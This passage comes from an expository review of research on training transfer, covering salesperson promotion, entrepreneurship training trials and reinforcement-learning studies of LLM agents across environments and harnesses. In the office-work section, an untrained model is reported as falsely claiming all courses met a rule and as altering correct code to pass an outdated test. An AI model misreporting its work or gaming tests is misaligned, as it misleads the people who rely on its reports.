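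These averages also leave out everyone who stayed in sales, and nobody knows how well those people would have done as managers. Benson and colleagues dealt with this by looking at borderline cases, people who were promoted only because their firm was making many promotions that month. A firm that wanted only good managers would hold everyone to the same standard, so its borderline strong and weak sellers should manage about equally well. But subordinates sold roughly 40% less than average under borderline managers from the top third of sellers. Under those from the bottom third they sold more than average, although how much more is very uncertain. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.004).

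Luck alone cannot explain this result. In Lazear's model, the best sellers do worse after promotion but are still the best candidates, whereas these firms could have found better managers among weaker sellers. Benson and colleagues also considered whether new managers had taken over their own teams just after an unusually good spell, but the relationship was, if anything, slightly stronger among managers who moved to a different team.

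Part of the reason may be that selling rewards people who work alone. Salespeople who never shared credit for a sale with a colleague, known in the trade as "lone wolves", were more likely than others to be promoted but tended to be worse managers. Those who had shared credit with many colleagues tended to be better managers. This evidence is weaker, because the collaborators' advantage is no longer statistically significant in the borderline comparison. Rewarding shared credit could also make it useless as a measure, since salespeople could add one another's names to their deals.

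### Why firms might accept worse managers

Benson and colleagues estimate that choosing the most promising manager in each team would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%, and that the firms' actual choices were slightly worse than picking a team member at random. Both estimates depend on a statistical model of how well people who never managed anyone would have managed, so they are less reliable than the comparison of borderline cases.

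Even if the estimates are right, the firms may not be making a mistake. Promotion rewards good sales as well as filling a job, so promoting a mediocre seller weakens everyone else's reason to sell. It can also drive people away. Salespeople who had outsold a newly promoted teammate were about 23 percentage points less likely than comparable colleagues to appear in the firm's records a year later.

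Firms also seem to adjust to the costs. They put less weight on sales when choosing managers if commissions and bonuses made up more of workers' pay, which gave workers another reason to sell. They also did so where managers had larger teams and a bad manager could do more damage. The existing policy would still be justified only if the benefit to motivation were worth at least the 30% that firms were giving up.

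A firm can have excellent reasons to promote its top seller and still get a poor manager, so the motive for a promotion doesn't affect whether success in one job predicts success in a broader one. Sales figures are an unusually clean measure of performance, so the problem was not poor measurement of the old job.

### Teaching initiative in Togo

A sales manager still works within a firm that sets the products, the targets and the pay. A small business owner has to decide all of these, which makes the work more open-ended. Researchers can also randomly choose which kind of training to offer each owner, so they can test whether training transfers as well as whether earlier performance predicts later success.

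Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017), in *Teaching Personal Initiative Beats Traditional Training in Boosting Small Business in West Africa*, did this with 1,500 small businesses in Lomé, the capital of Togo. The owners had an average of nine years of education, and half of the businesses made $84 a month or less. Campos and colleagues divided them at random into three groups of 500:

- **Conventional training** covered accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a business.
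- **Personal-initiative training** taught owners to look for opportunities, set goals, plan, learn from feedback and keep going after setbacks.
- **The control group** received no training.

Both courses had 36 hours of classes over four weeks, then monthly visits from a trainer for four months. They cost about the same, and about 84% of the owners invited to each took part.

Four surveys tracked the businesses over the next two and a half years. Owners given a place on the initiative course made 30% more profit than the control group, or about $60 a month more. The gain from conventional training was 11%, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3% to 25%, so the true gain could have been zero or substantial. The difference between the two courses is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014).

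Initiative training also led owners to introduce more new products, including more that were their own idea and new to the neighbourhood. More surprisingly, they adopted almost as many standard business practices as owners on the conventional course, which taught the practices directly. Conventional training had a larger effect on only some practices, such as record-keeping. Owners who had learned to look for improvements apparently found many of the standard practices by themselves.

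*Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect lasted. After seven years, owners from the initiative course were making $91 a month more than the control group, a gain of 52%. The gain from conventional training was about a third as large and still not statistically significant. The gain from the initiative course was much larger for men, at $148 a month, than for women, whose gain of $39 could be due to chance. Men had also built up much more equipment and other capital. Campos and colleagues suggest that many women may work in trades with less room to grow, or may have spent their earlier gains on their households, but the data could not establish the reason.

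### Can narrow skills supply initiative?

The trial is good evidence that a course can teach initiative. It assigned participants at random to two courses of equal length, and the benefits appeared in profits rather than in a test resembling the lessons. Higher profits are a more practical benefit than the memory-training experiments achieved.

Narrow business skills may still have helped in Togo. Conventional training also raised owners' measured initiative, by a little over half as much as the course designed to do so. It may also have raised profits by 11%, which would fit the results of similar courses elsewhere. VoxDev's *Training Entrepreneurs* (2025), a review of research on business courses, reports that conventional training has modest positive effects on average, large enough to make it a reasonable investment because the courses are cheap.

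The owners in Togo had also been running businesses for at least a year, and most for much longer. They had customers, knew their trades and made their own decisions, so initiative training may have helped them use skills they already had, much as a hint helps people who know the story of the general and the fortress solve the doctor's problem. The training might help people without that experience much less. A fairer test of the step from narrow to open-ended work would start with bookkeepers or salespeople who had never run a business. Researchers would train some of them in initiative and give all of them a business to run.

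Initiative training had weaker effects in Jamaica and Ethiopia than in Togo, according to Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation that tests anti-poverty programmes. *The Impact of Soft Skills Training for Entrepreneurs in Jamaica* (Ubfal, Arraiz and Beuermann, 2020) reports a randomised trial with 945 entrepreneurs. The training improved business results at first, mainly among men, but these gains had disappeared twelve months later. A course that combined soft skills with conventional business training had no statistically significant effect at any point. After twelve months, the Jamaican entrepreneurs still persevered more after setbacks in a task with real rewards, but this was no longer making their businesses more successful.

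## Does training an AI agent in one environment improve it in others?

Experiments on training transfer are easier to run with AI agents than with people, because identical copies of a model do not differ in talent or motivation. Researchers can also try every combination of training and test environments, such as training in a shop and testing in a kitchen, and the reverse.

These experiments grew out of work on single questions, such as mathematics problems. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Huan and colleagues (2025) that reinforcement learning on such questions preserves a model's other abilities better than training it to imitate example answers. Transfer is harder for agents because a new environment can change the available commands and the form of the replies as well as the subject.

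### Five small worlds

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two versions of Qwen2.5, a downloadable Chinese model. One has 3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and the other has 7 billion, so both are small by current standards. The study used five text-based environments:

- **WebShop** is an imitation online shop where the agent searches and clicks to buy an item that fits a description.
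- **SearchQA** asks questions that the agent answers with the help of a search engine.
- **TextCraft** involves collecting and combining materials to make objects, as in the game Minecraft.
- **ALFWorld** is a simulated home with chores such as finding two knives and putting them in a drawer.
- **BabyAI** is a grid of rooms where the agent moves around, opens doors and picks things up.

During training, the agent attempted each task eight times. The training procedure then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

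advantage = (score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight attempts fail, none is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the task.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

Xi and colleagues first looked at transfer within each environment. They sorted tasks into easy and hard ones by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. Training on only the easy WebShop tasks raised the model's score on the hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Training on the hard tasks raised it to 81.4, so the easy tasks gave almost all of the benefit of training on the hard ones.

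Easy practice led to gains in every environment, but it helped less in SearchQA, where it raised the 7B model's score on hard questions from 10.4 to 21.1. Practice on hard questions raised it to 27.0. Training also made the agents more efficient. In BabyAI, practice on easy tasks cut the 3B model's average number of turns per task from 10.8 to 4.2.

Going from easy to hard tasks in WebShop is near transfer because both use the same search box, page layout and buttons. An agent that has learned to use these has already overcome much of the difficulty of the hard tasks.

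### From one environment to another

Xi and colleagues then trained each model in one environment and tested it in all five. The gain in the training environment is the held-in gain, and the average gain in the other four is the held-out gain. Dividing one by the other gives a simple measure of how far the benefit spreads:

transfer ratio = held-out gain ÷ held-in gain

| Training environment | 3B: held-in | 3B: held-out | 3B: ratio | 7B: held-in | 7B: held-out | 7B: ratio |
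|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 72.6 | 6.3 | 9% | 57.9 | 4.8 | 8% |
| SearchQA | 18.1 | 4.7 | 26% | 14.9 | 5.9 | 40% |
| TextCraft | 59.4 | −0.7 | −1% | 47.3 | 6.7 | 14% |
| ALFWorld | 78.6 | 4.9 | 6% | 65.4 | 3.1 | 5% |
| BabyAI | 24.7 | 1.4 | 6% | 21.8 | −3.2 | −15% |

Training the 3B model in ALFWorld, for example, raised its score there by 78.6 points and its scores elsewhere by an average of 4.9, about 6% as much. Across all five training environments, the average gain in unfamiliar environments was 3.3 points for the 3B model and 3.4 for the 7B model, or 7% and 8% of the average gain in the training environment. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell. The first version of the paper calls this transfer "weaker" than transfer within an environment. The later version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable",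 which better describes the mixture of gains and losses.

The ratios are less precise than they look because a point means different things on different tests. The 7B model started at 67.0 in BabyAI, so it could gain at most 33 points there, but it started at 26.6 in ALFWorld and could gain 73. WebShop and BabyAI also give partial credit, while the other three tests are all or nothing. SearchQA has the highest ratios mainly because training on it raised the SearchQA score so little. If the SearchQA test were doubled in length by adding impossible questions, the 7B model's held-in gain would halve and its ratio would double to 79%, without any change to the model. The table can support the conclusion that most of the benefit stayed in the training environment, but it can't support a ranking of the five environments.

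### Why some training helped and some did harm

The largest gain in an unfamiliar environment came from training on SearchQA, which raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The model had fairly clearly learned to search better. In an example that Xi and colleagues examined, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got a page of irrelevant products, while the trained model searched for the important details and found the right item. Both environments involve searching, so identical-elements theory would predict some transfer.

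That explanation would not predict such small transfer in the opposite direction, where training in WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1 points. Xi and colleagues found that SearchQA and ALFWorld scores were hard to improve by training in other environments, and attribute this to the strict rules and uninformative feedback in those two. ALFWorld, for instance, answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens."

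The largest loss was also in WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI. Its average score in the other three unfamiliar environments rose slightly, so this one fall accounts for all of BabyAI's negative ratio. BabyAI lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the model came to depend on the list. But the same training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list cannot be a complete explanation. Chance may also have contributed, because the study gives only one result for each combination and results can vary between training runs.

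### One environment after another

Developers usually train a model on more than one task, and training on a later task can lower performance on an earlier one, which is called forgetting. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all 20 ordered pairs. Forgetting was usually slight, with an average loss of about 2 points in the earlier environment. Training on TextCraft after WebShop, for example, lowered the WebShop score from 86.5 to 86.3. The worst case was training on SearchQA after TextCraft, which lowered the TextCraft score from 80.9 to 71.6. *TSRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example solutions.

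In Xi and colleagues' results, these models did worse in the second environment than models trained only there in 15 of the 20 pairs, and they scored about 2 points lower on average across all 20. Xi and colleagues nevertheless say that the models did at least as well overall. Experience in one environment gave no general advantage in learning the next, at least in the final scores.

Training in a second environment also added little to performance in the three environments the model had not yet seen. The average gain was 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 after training in a single environment. Results varied widely between pairs. Training in ALFWorld and then SearchQA raised scores in unseen environments by an average of 15.1 points, while ALFWorld and then WebShop lowered them by 4.9. Order also mattered. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than training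 in SearchQA first.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or with the tasks mixed together. The two methods gave similar results, although skill in ALFWorld and SearchQA faded more during the long sequences. A small model can evidently hold five such skills at once, but these runs cannot measure transfer because they left no unfamiliar environment to test.

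### When training damages other skills

Liu and colleagues found that training an agent in one environment mostly made it worse in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and repeated each experiment three times with different random seeds. Their four environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target on a small grid. SciWorld is a simulated laboratory with tasks such as finding out whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

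The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. A short period of reinforcement learning in WebShop raised its success rate there to 34.4%, and Liu and colleagues used this "lightly trained" model as one starting point. The success rate in SciWorld stayed near zero even after extensive reinforcement learning, as one would expect when there are almost no successful attempts to reinforce. They therefore made a "warmed-up" model by training it to imitate expert solutions in SciWorld and recorded attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

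The table gives the warmed-up model's success rates (%) before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning in each environment.

| Training environment | Gain there | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | – | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0 | – | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0 | 34.0 | – | 13.0 |
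| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

All twelve scores outside the training environment fell, giving transfer ratios between −10% and −16%. For the lightly trained model, four of six such scores fell. Liu and colleagues also observed that these scores dropped as training continued and the score in the training environment rose.

These results probably differ from Xi and colleagues' partly because these models had more to forget. The lightly trained model scored 34.4% in WebShop because it had recently been trained there. Training in ALFWorld then reduced its score to 15.2%, which was still far above the original model's. Xi and colleagues started from the released Qwen models, without this earlier training. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so it is unclear how much of the difference each factor explains.

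### Why a box puzzle did less harm than housework

SciWorld looks much more like ALFWorld than like Sokoban. In both SciWorld and ALFWorld, the agent walks between rooms, opens containers and moves objects. Yet training in ALFWorld reduced the model's success on SciWorld's laboratory tasks from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training in Sokoban reduced it only to 13.0%.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the training environment, the richness of its observations and the complexity of the planning it requires. They measure richness by the length of the observations. A typical Sokoban observation has 3,114 characters, about twice as many as ALFWorld's 1,572, so the agent gets more practice at finding the relevant details. They measure planning complexity by the average number of steps per attempt, counting each failure as 50 steps, the maximum. The averages were 44.0 for Sokoban,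 43.5 for SciWorld, 42.0 for ALFWorld and 33.9 for WebShop. A Sokoban player can push the box but not pull it, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. Planning ahead and picking out relevant details are useful in more environments than knowing where people keep household objects.

This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Liu and colleagues identified the two properties after seeing the results, and with only four environments, many other properties would fit those results equally well. The step counts for ALFWorld and Sokoban differ by only 2.0 steps, and they partly reflect how often the starting model failed.

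Sokoban's advantage in SciWorld also depended on how long the training lasted. After 150 steps, the model trained in Sokoban had improved much less there than the other model had in ALFWorld, so it might simply have changed less. Liu and colleagues tested this by doubling the Sokoban training, which raised the Sokoban gain to 68.4 points. SciWorld success then fell to 9.7%, slightly below the figure after ALFWorld training. WebShop success held up better, at 36.9% compared with 30.5%, so the explanation may still be partly right.

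Training in one environment may even make an agent worse in another that looks similar but requires different habits, an effect called negative transfer. For example, ALFWorld gives the agent a list of complete commands to choose from, while SciWorld gives it command patterns and a list of objects to combine. An agent used to choosing complete commands might handle SciWorld's format badly, though nobody has tested this.

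### Adding irrelevant details

Liu and colleagues could test one of their two properties directly. In half of the training attempts, they lengthened the observations by adding details irrelevant to the task. They added objects such as a greasy pan to the home, more advertisements to the shop, and rubble beyond the walls to the Sokoban puzzle. The goals, commands and rewards stayed the same.

Eleven of the fifteen scores outside the training environment were higher than after ordinary training, three were lower and one was unchanged. The average improvement was 2.8 percentage points. The largest was in WebShop after Sokoban training, where the lightly trained model succeeded 24.8% of the time, compared with 15.0% after ordinary training. The extra text usually reduced the losses but didn't prevent them, since only one score ended above its starting level.

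Because nothing else changed, this is good evidence that the added text caused the improvement. It is weaker evidence about why the original environments differed. The added text was useless by design, so the agents may have learned to ignore distractions, but most of the text in a Sokoban observation describes the puzzle itself. The evidence for the claim about planning complexity is only correlational, because no experiment changed how much planning a task required.

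### Imitation and reasoning

The warm-up protected the skills it covered. Training in Sokoban cut WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the lightly trained model, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the warmed-up model. The recorded WebShop attempts came from a model of the same kind and included failures, so seeing how an environment responds may be enough for a model to retain knowledge of it.

Results were worse on Sokoban, which the warm-up did not cover. After training in ALFWorld, the lightly trained model's success rate on Sokoban rose from 12.5% to 14.0%, while the warmed-up model's fell from 14.1% to 9.8%. Liu and colleagues conclude that warming up a model with imitation training makes the skills left out more fragile. The evidence comes from a single puzzle, but developers who don't know where an agent will work have reason to make the warm-up examples as varied as possible.

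Step-by-step reasoning, which agents in these experiments normally wrote out before each action, had a larger effect. Without it, the lightly trained model did slightly better in ALFWorld after training there, with 77.0% success instead of 73.0%, so results from the training environment alone would not have revealed any harm. But its success in WebShop fell from 15.2% to 0.8%, and the warmed-up model's fell from 30.5% to 1.0%.

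Reasoning did not improve every score. Models trained in WebShop solved more Sokoban puzzles without reasoning than with it. The agents trained without reasoning were also tested without it, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning during training from its effect during testing.

### Shared structure and shared tools

Later studies give a better idea of what two environments need to have in common for training in one to help in the other. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six kinds of negotiation and scored its performance in each from 0 to 1. Two of them, Craigslist and Marketplace, involve haggling over a price. Training in Craigslist raised the Marketplace score from 0.17 to 0.49, and training in Marketplace raised the Craigslist score from 0.32 to 0.50. But training the model to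 negotiate meeting times lowered its Craigslist score to 0.17 and its job-offer score from 0.48 to 0.31.

A model's skill in its training environment poorly predicted its improvement in others. The model trained in Marketplace scored 0.84 there, the highest of the six specialists, but its average score in the other five negotiations barely changed. Training order also mattered more than in Xi and colleagues' five-environment runs. When Hua and colleagues trained one model on all six negotiations in an order chosen to limit losses in performance, it averaged 0.63, compared with 0.56 for a deliberately bad order.

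Transfer seems easier when the tools stay the same. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that type commands into a computer terminal, using tasks from eight fields, including debugging, data and security. Training in only four fields improved overall performance as much as training in all eight, and training in only two still improved it substantially. In every field, the agent typed commands into the same kind of terminal and read the same kind of reply.

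Yao and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning mostly changes how an agent combines skills it already has. In their data, general habits such as avoiding repetition predicted success much better than the particular skills an agent used. But a habit that predicts success does not always cause it. Penalising repetition improved performance overall, while rewarding agents for checking their work before finishing did not, even though agents that checked succeeded more often.

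Training can improve an agent even on tasks that do not closely resemble the training tasks. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on tasks that span several environments and found average gains even on the tasks outside the training set that least resembled it. Greater similarity did not consistently bring larger gains. The kind of similarity that helps transfer may be hard to recognise in advance, and similar text is evidently not a reliable sign of it.

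### Small models, toy worlds and short training

Both Xi and colleagues and Liu and colleagues used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are far less capable than the leading agents of late 2026. The tasks were also short, with at most 20 turns in Xi and colleagues' tests, and most of Liu and colleagues' results come from 150 steps of training. Every task had a stated goal and an automatic score. Even a high transfer ratio between such environments would show only that practice at one narrow task helps with another.

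A larger model in a more realistic environment has done better. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a 357-billion-parameter model on 1,000 customer-support tasks set in an imaginary computer shop. Its success rate rose by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks of the same kind and by 2.0 to 7.4 points on four outside tests, a transfer ratio of about 45%. One of the outside tests, Toolathlon, covers 32 software applications and includes jobs such as grading coursework and managing servers. The model's success rate on it rose from 18.8% to 25.6%.

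The outside tests all involved using software tools, as the training did, so the agent faced a smaller change than one that moves from a grid world to a shop. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and has an interest in the result. They credit the realism and variety of the tasks, but they did not train the same model in a simpler environment for comparison, so the size of the model could be just as important.

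*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports even broader gains in a related skill, predicting how an environment will respond. Training a 35-billion-parameter model to predict a computer terminal's replies raised its score by 14.2 points. Its predictions for software projects, web searches and other tools also improved, by 5.0 to 11.8 points. The experiment measured only predictions, though an agent that can foresee the results of its actions should be able to plan better.

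No study has trained both small and large models on the same set of simple and realistic environments, so the separate effects of model size and environment realism remain unknown. An environment's subject may also matter less than what its tasks require of an agent. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes environments by those requirements rather than by subject.

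## Does training on many kinds of work transfer further?

In the small text worlds, training in one environment mostly improved performance in that same environment. Commercial developers train agents on a much wider range of work, which might teach habits that are useful almost anywhere. Surge AI, the company behind the Corecraft experiment, tested this by training a model on many kinds of office work and then measuring its performance on programming, which the training tasks did not cover.

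### From office work to software

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) and *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* describe the same experiment. The model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, is downloadable and has 122 billion parameters, about 10 billion of which are active at a time. The 363 training tasks fell into 27 categories, including spreadsheets, slides, scheduling and web research. A typical task would be to review a company's software subscriptions and recommend which to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Successful attempts usually took 30 to 40 tool calls, and a program scored the finished work against a list of criteria.

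The original model rarely completed these tasks, so Surge first trained it to imitate 3,000 high-scoring attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. Surge then trained it with reinforcement learning on the same 363 tasks, with eight attempts at each and partial credit for meeting some of the criteria.

| Test | What it covers | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 40 new tasks of the training kind | 10.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
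| Toolathlon | Long jobs across many applications | 22.2 | 31.8 | 9.6 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with a simulated customer | 54.8 | 60.1 | 5.3 |
| BFCL-V4 | Choosing software functions and filling in their details | 55.7 | 59.2 | 3.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repairing real software projects | 20.5 | 26.3 | 5.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Difficult work in a command-line terminal | 44.9 | 47.7 | 2.8 |

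The τ²-Bench scores come from an earlier round of testing than the others. The average gain on the five outside tests was 5.4 points, or 31% of the gain on the held-out office tasks. This transfer ratio is well above the 7% and 8% from Xi and colleagues' small worlds, but it depends on just 40 office tasks, of which the model completed 4 before training and 11 afterwards. A rough 95% confidence interval for the office gain runs from 1 to 34 points, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

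The programming result is more certain. Surge ran both versions of the model on 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and by the same rough calculation, the gain is between 1.5 and 10 points.

### What may have carried over

Ritchie and colleagues attribute the transfer to "goal-directed execution", the ability to stay on track through a long task with many parts. They divide it into four habits:

- **Forming goals:** choosing an immediate target that serves the larger task.
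- **Tracking the state of the work:** collecting the relevant facts and keeping hold of them.
- **Keeping the parent goal:** sticking to the original requirements while fixing a smaller problem.
- **Checking completion:** finding real evidence that the work is done.

They found each habit in both office work and programming by comparing attempts at the same task before and after training. In one office task, the model had to plan a schedule that used only second-year courses. Before training, the model noted the rule and correctly excluded a first-year statistics course. Later, while fixing an overloaded semester, it added that course and reported that every course met the rule. After training, the model fixed the semester by moving a different course.

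The original model made a similar mistake on a programming task. The task was to write code that decodes text without losing the characters that mark line endings. The original model did this correctly, then found an old test that required the code to remove a line ending, and changed the code to pass the test. The trained model treated the test as out of date and kept the correct code.

No simple statistic measures how well a model keeps the parent goal, so the evidence for that habit is individual cases like these. Some of the other habits produced measurable changes across all 731 programming tasks. The model ran a formal test in 73.3% of attempts, up from 37.5%. It added an average of 111.7 lines, down from 415.5, and spent less time rereading information it had already seen.

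These changes accompanied the higher score but may not have caused it. For example, rewarding terminal agents for checking their work did not improve performance in Yao and colleagues' study. The paired cases are also limited to tasks that the original model failed and the trained model completed, so Ritchie and colleagues could find only improvements. Studying the tasks that only the original model completed would show whether training had also removed useful habits.

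### Simpler explanations

Part of the gain may come from the trained model simply trying harder. Ritchie and colleagues describe the reward as the fraction of criteria that an attempt met, but *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* adds a detail. An attempt that met fewer than half of the criteria still earned at least

0.05 × (number of tool calls, up to 6) + 0.05 if it ended normally + 0.05 if it used more than three different tools

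An attempt that achieved nothing could therefore earn 0.40, as much as one that met two fifths of the criteria. This teaches a model to keep working and finish properly, which helps on almost any test. In an earlier round of testing, the largest gain on Toolathlon was in office work, from zero to 16.5%. Surge's researchers acknowledge that the model may just have become more willing to start and finish such tasks. They did not train a version without the minimum reward, so nobody knows how much that reward contributed.

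The tests were also closer to the training than their names suggest. Surge modelled its training tasks on Toolathlon and reused some of its tools, but none of its tasks. The training also included work in a command-line terminal, the setting of Terminal-Bench 2. Thorndike and Woodworth would have counted these overlaps as identical elements.

Imitation may matter as much as reinforcement learning. The model learned to copy attempts by Kimi K2.6, which could complete many tasks that the original model could not. It may have picked up general habits this way, in which case the broad gains would come partly from the choice of teacher. The experiment did not measure the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately.

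Surge also completed only one full training run. It sells training data of this kind. More passes through the same tasks did not help and eventually made the model worse, which suggests that it had begun to memorise them.

A comparable experiment at Meta showed no clear transfer to programming. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, Muse Glimmer-30B, on 9,600 tasks for a simulated personal assistant that handles email, calendars and contacts. Like Surge's tasks, these included no programming. The model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro went from 45.8% to 46.3%, well within the margin of error. The model had already been trained in tool use and began with more than twice the score of Surge's model, so it may have had less to gain. But the result is a reason not to assume that training on office work generally improves programming.

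### One company or many services

Surge's two experiments allow a loose comparison between narrow and broad training. *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) trained GLM 4.6 only on customer support at one imaginary computer shop, while the later experiment covered 27 kinds of work. The shop had more than 2,500 linked records, such as orders, warranties and stock levels, and the agent had 23 tools. Among the tests outside this shop, the model improved most on customer service for another retailer, where its score rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

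Training in the shop raised the Toolathlon score by 6.8 points, while the broad training raised it by 9.6. Breadth may explain the difference, but the model, the imitation stage or the tools that the broad training shared with the test may also explain it. Practice in one detailed setting was evidently enough for a substantial gain. It also made the agent more reliable, raising the number of tasks it completed in all three runs from 10 to 19 out of 108.

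*CrossEnv* gives a more direct comparison, because it trained copies of the same small model on tasks within one service and on tasks that connect several. In a connected task, information from one service determines the right action in another. For example, an agent might have to book a restaurant that suits both the arrival time of a flight and the location of a hotel.

All the training began with imitating 800 solutions to single-service tasks. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores (%) on three outside tests.

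| Test | Original model | After imitation | Then single-service practice | Then connected practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| DeepPlanning (shopping under constraints) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Claw-Eval (general assistance) | 14.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 20.0 |

Connected practice did better on all three tests, but it clearly beat both other kinds of training only on Claw-Eval. On τ²-Bench, it only recovered what imitation had lost. The difference on DeepPlanning was tiny.

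*CrossEnv* also tested agents on services they had used before but never together in training. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose by 16 points on these new combinations, compared with 28 on familiar ones. The 4-billion-parameter model gained 24 points on new combinations and 30 on familiar ones. Agents can therefore learn something about coordinating services that applies beyond the particular pairs they trained on.

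Training tasks required at most 14 tool calls, but the two larger models also improved on tasks requiring 24 to 28. The score was the share of checks an agent passed, not the share of tasks it completed, so an agent that booked the flight and hotel correctly but reserved a table for the wrong evening would still score well.

### Changing the rules as well as the tasks

More tasks do not necessarily mean more variety. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that agents need practice in environments with different rules, and that developers often confuse this with adding tasks. They describe an environment as

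E = (S, A, T, O, Ω, Y)

where S is the set of possible situations, A the available actions and T the way actions change the situation. O is the set of possible observations, Ω determines what the agent observes in each situation, and Y is the feedback it can receive, such as a score or an error message. Developers can then expand training in three ways.

| What they add | What stays the same | Example with invoices |
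|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | Tasks and rules | More attempts at matching the same invoices |
| Tasks | Rules | Refunds and disputed bills in the same accounting program |
| Environments | Neither | Another program with different commands, approval steps and error messages |

Two environments are different only if an agent could tell them apart. Two accounting programs written in different programming languages are the same environment if they respond identically to everything the agent does. By this definition, Yao and colleagues' eight fields of terminal work mostly added new tasks, not new environments, which may be why training in four of them worked as well as training in all eight.

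Zhang and colleagues reason that an agent can master one set of rules by learning procedures suited to those rules. When the rules keep changing, those procedures fail, and the agent has to work out how each new environment behaves. It should then cope better with environments that were not in its training.

The paper argues for this position but does not test it experimentally. The main question is whether an agent trained on many sets of rules learns to investigate new ones or only learns more procedures. An agent that had learned enough procedures would appear generally skilled on most tests, but would still fail in an environment unlike any it had trained in.

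Building enough environments by hand is expensive, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, had a model write its own. In one role the model writes a small environment as a computer program, along with a hint about how to solve it. In another role it attempts the environment with and without the hint. Its reward for writing the environment is

score with the hint − score without the hint

An environment gets no reward if it is impossible, because the hint doesn't help, or if it is so easy that the model doesn't need the hint. The reward therefore favours environments just beyond what the model can do alone. On eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, a 30-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best model trained on a fixed set of environments. Changing the environments as the model improves seems to help, although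 tests with known answers, such as those in mathematics, may not show how well a model handles open-ended work.

### Changing the harness

The rules an agent encounters also depend on its harness. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) kept the tasks the same and varied five parts of the harness: the instructions, tools, form of the observations, handling of past messages and working procedure. Each part had three versions, giving 3⁵ = 243 possible harnesses.

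Training on every harness would leave little practice on each, so Bai and colleagues chose a balanced sample in which every pair of versions from two different parts appeared equally often. Any two parts have 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs, so the sample size must be a multiple of 9. A result called the Rao bound also requires at least 1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11 harnesses. The smallest number that meets both conditions is 18, which is the number they used.

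The table compares two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one trained with a single harness and the other with 18. The scores are success rates (%) on office-style tasks that neither copy was trained on.

| Harness in the test | Trained with one harness | Trained with 18 harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| The one harness | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| 18 new combinations | 48.1 | 58.6 |
| Claude Code, a commercial harness | 46.0 | 49.6 |

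A model trained with one harness scored nearly 12 points lower when only the harness changed. Training with 18 harnesses removed almost all of that difference for new combinations of the same parts, without meaningfully lowering the score with the original harness. The gain was smaller in Claude Code, whose parts were new to the model.

The choice of harnesses also mattered. With the same amount of training, a smaller model did better after practicing with Bai and colleagues' balanced set of 18 than with a random 18 or all 243. More variety can therefore be worse if the model gets too little practice with each variation.

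### When tools and instructions change unexpectedly

An agent can complete almost every task in its training environment and still fail when something small changes. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen2.5-7B to use a fixed set of tools to answer questions about places and do calculations. One version learned by imitating correct solutions and another by reinforcement learning, and both got nearly perfect scores while the tools stayed the same.

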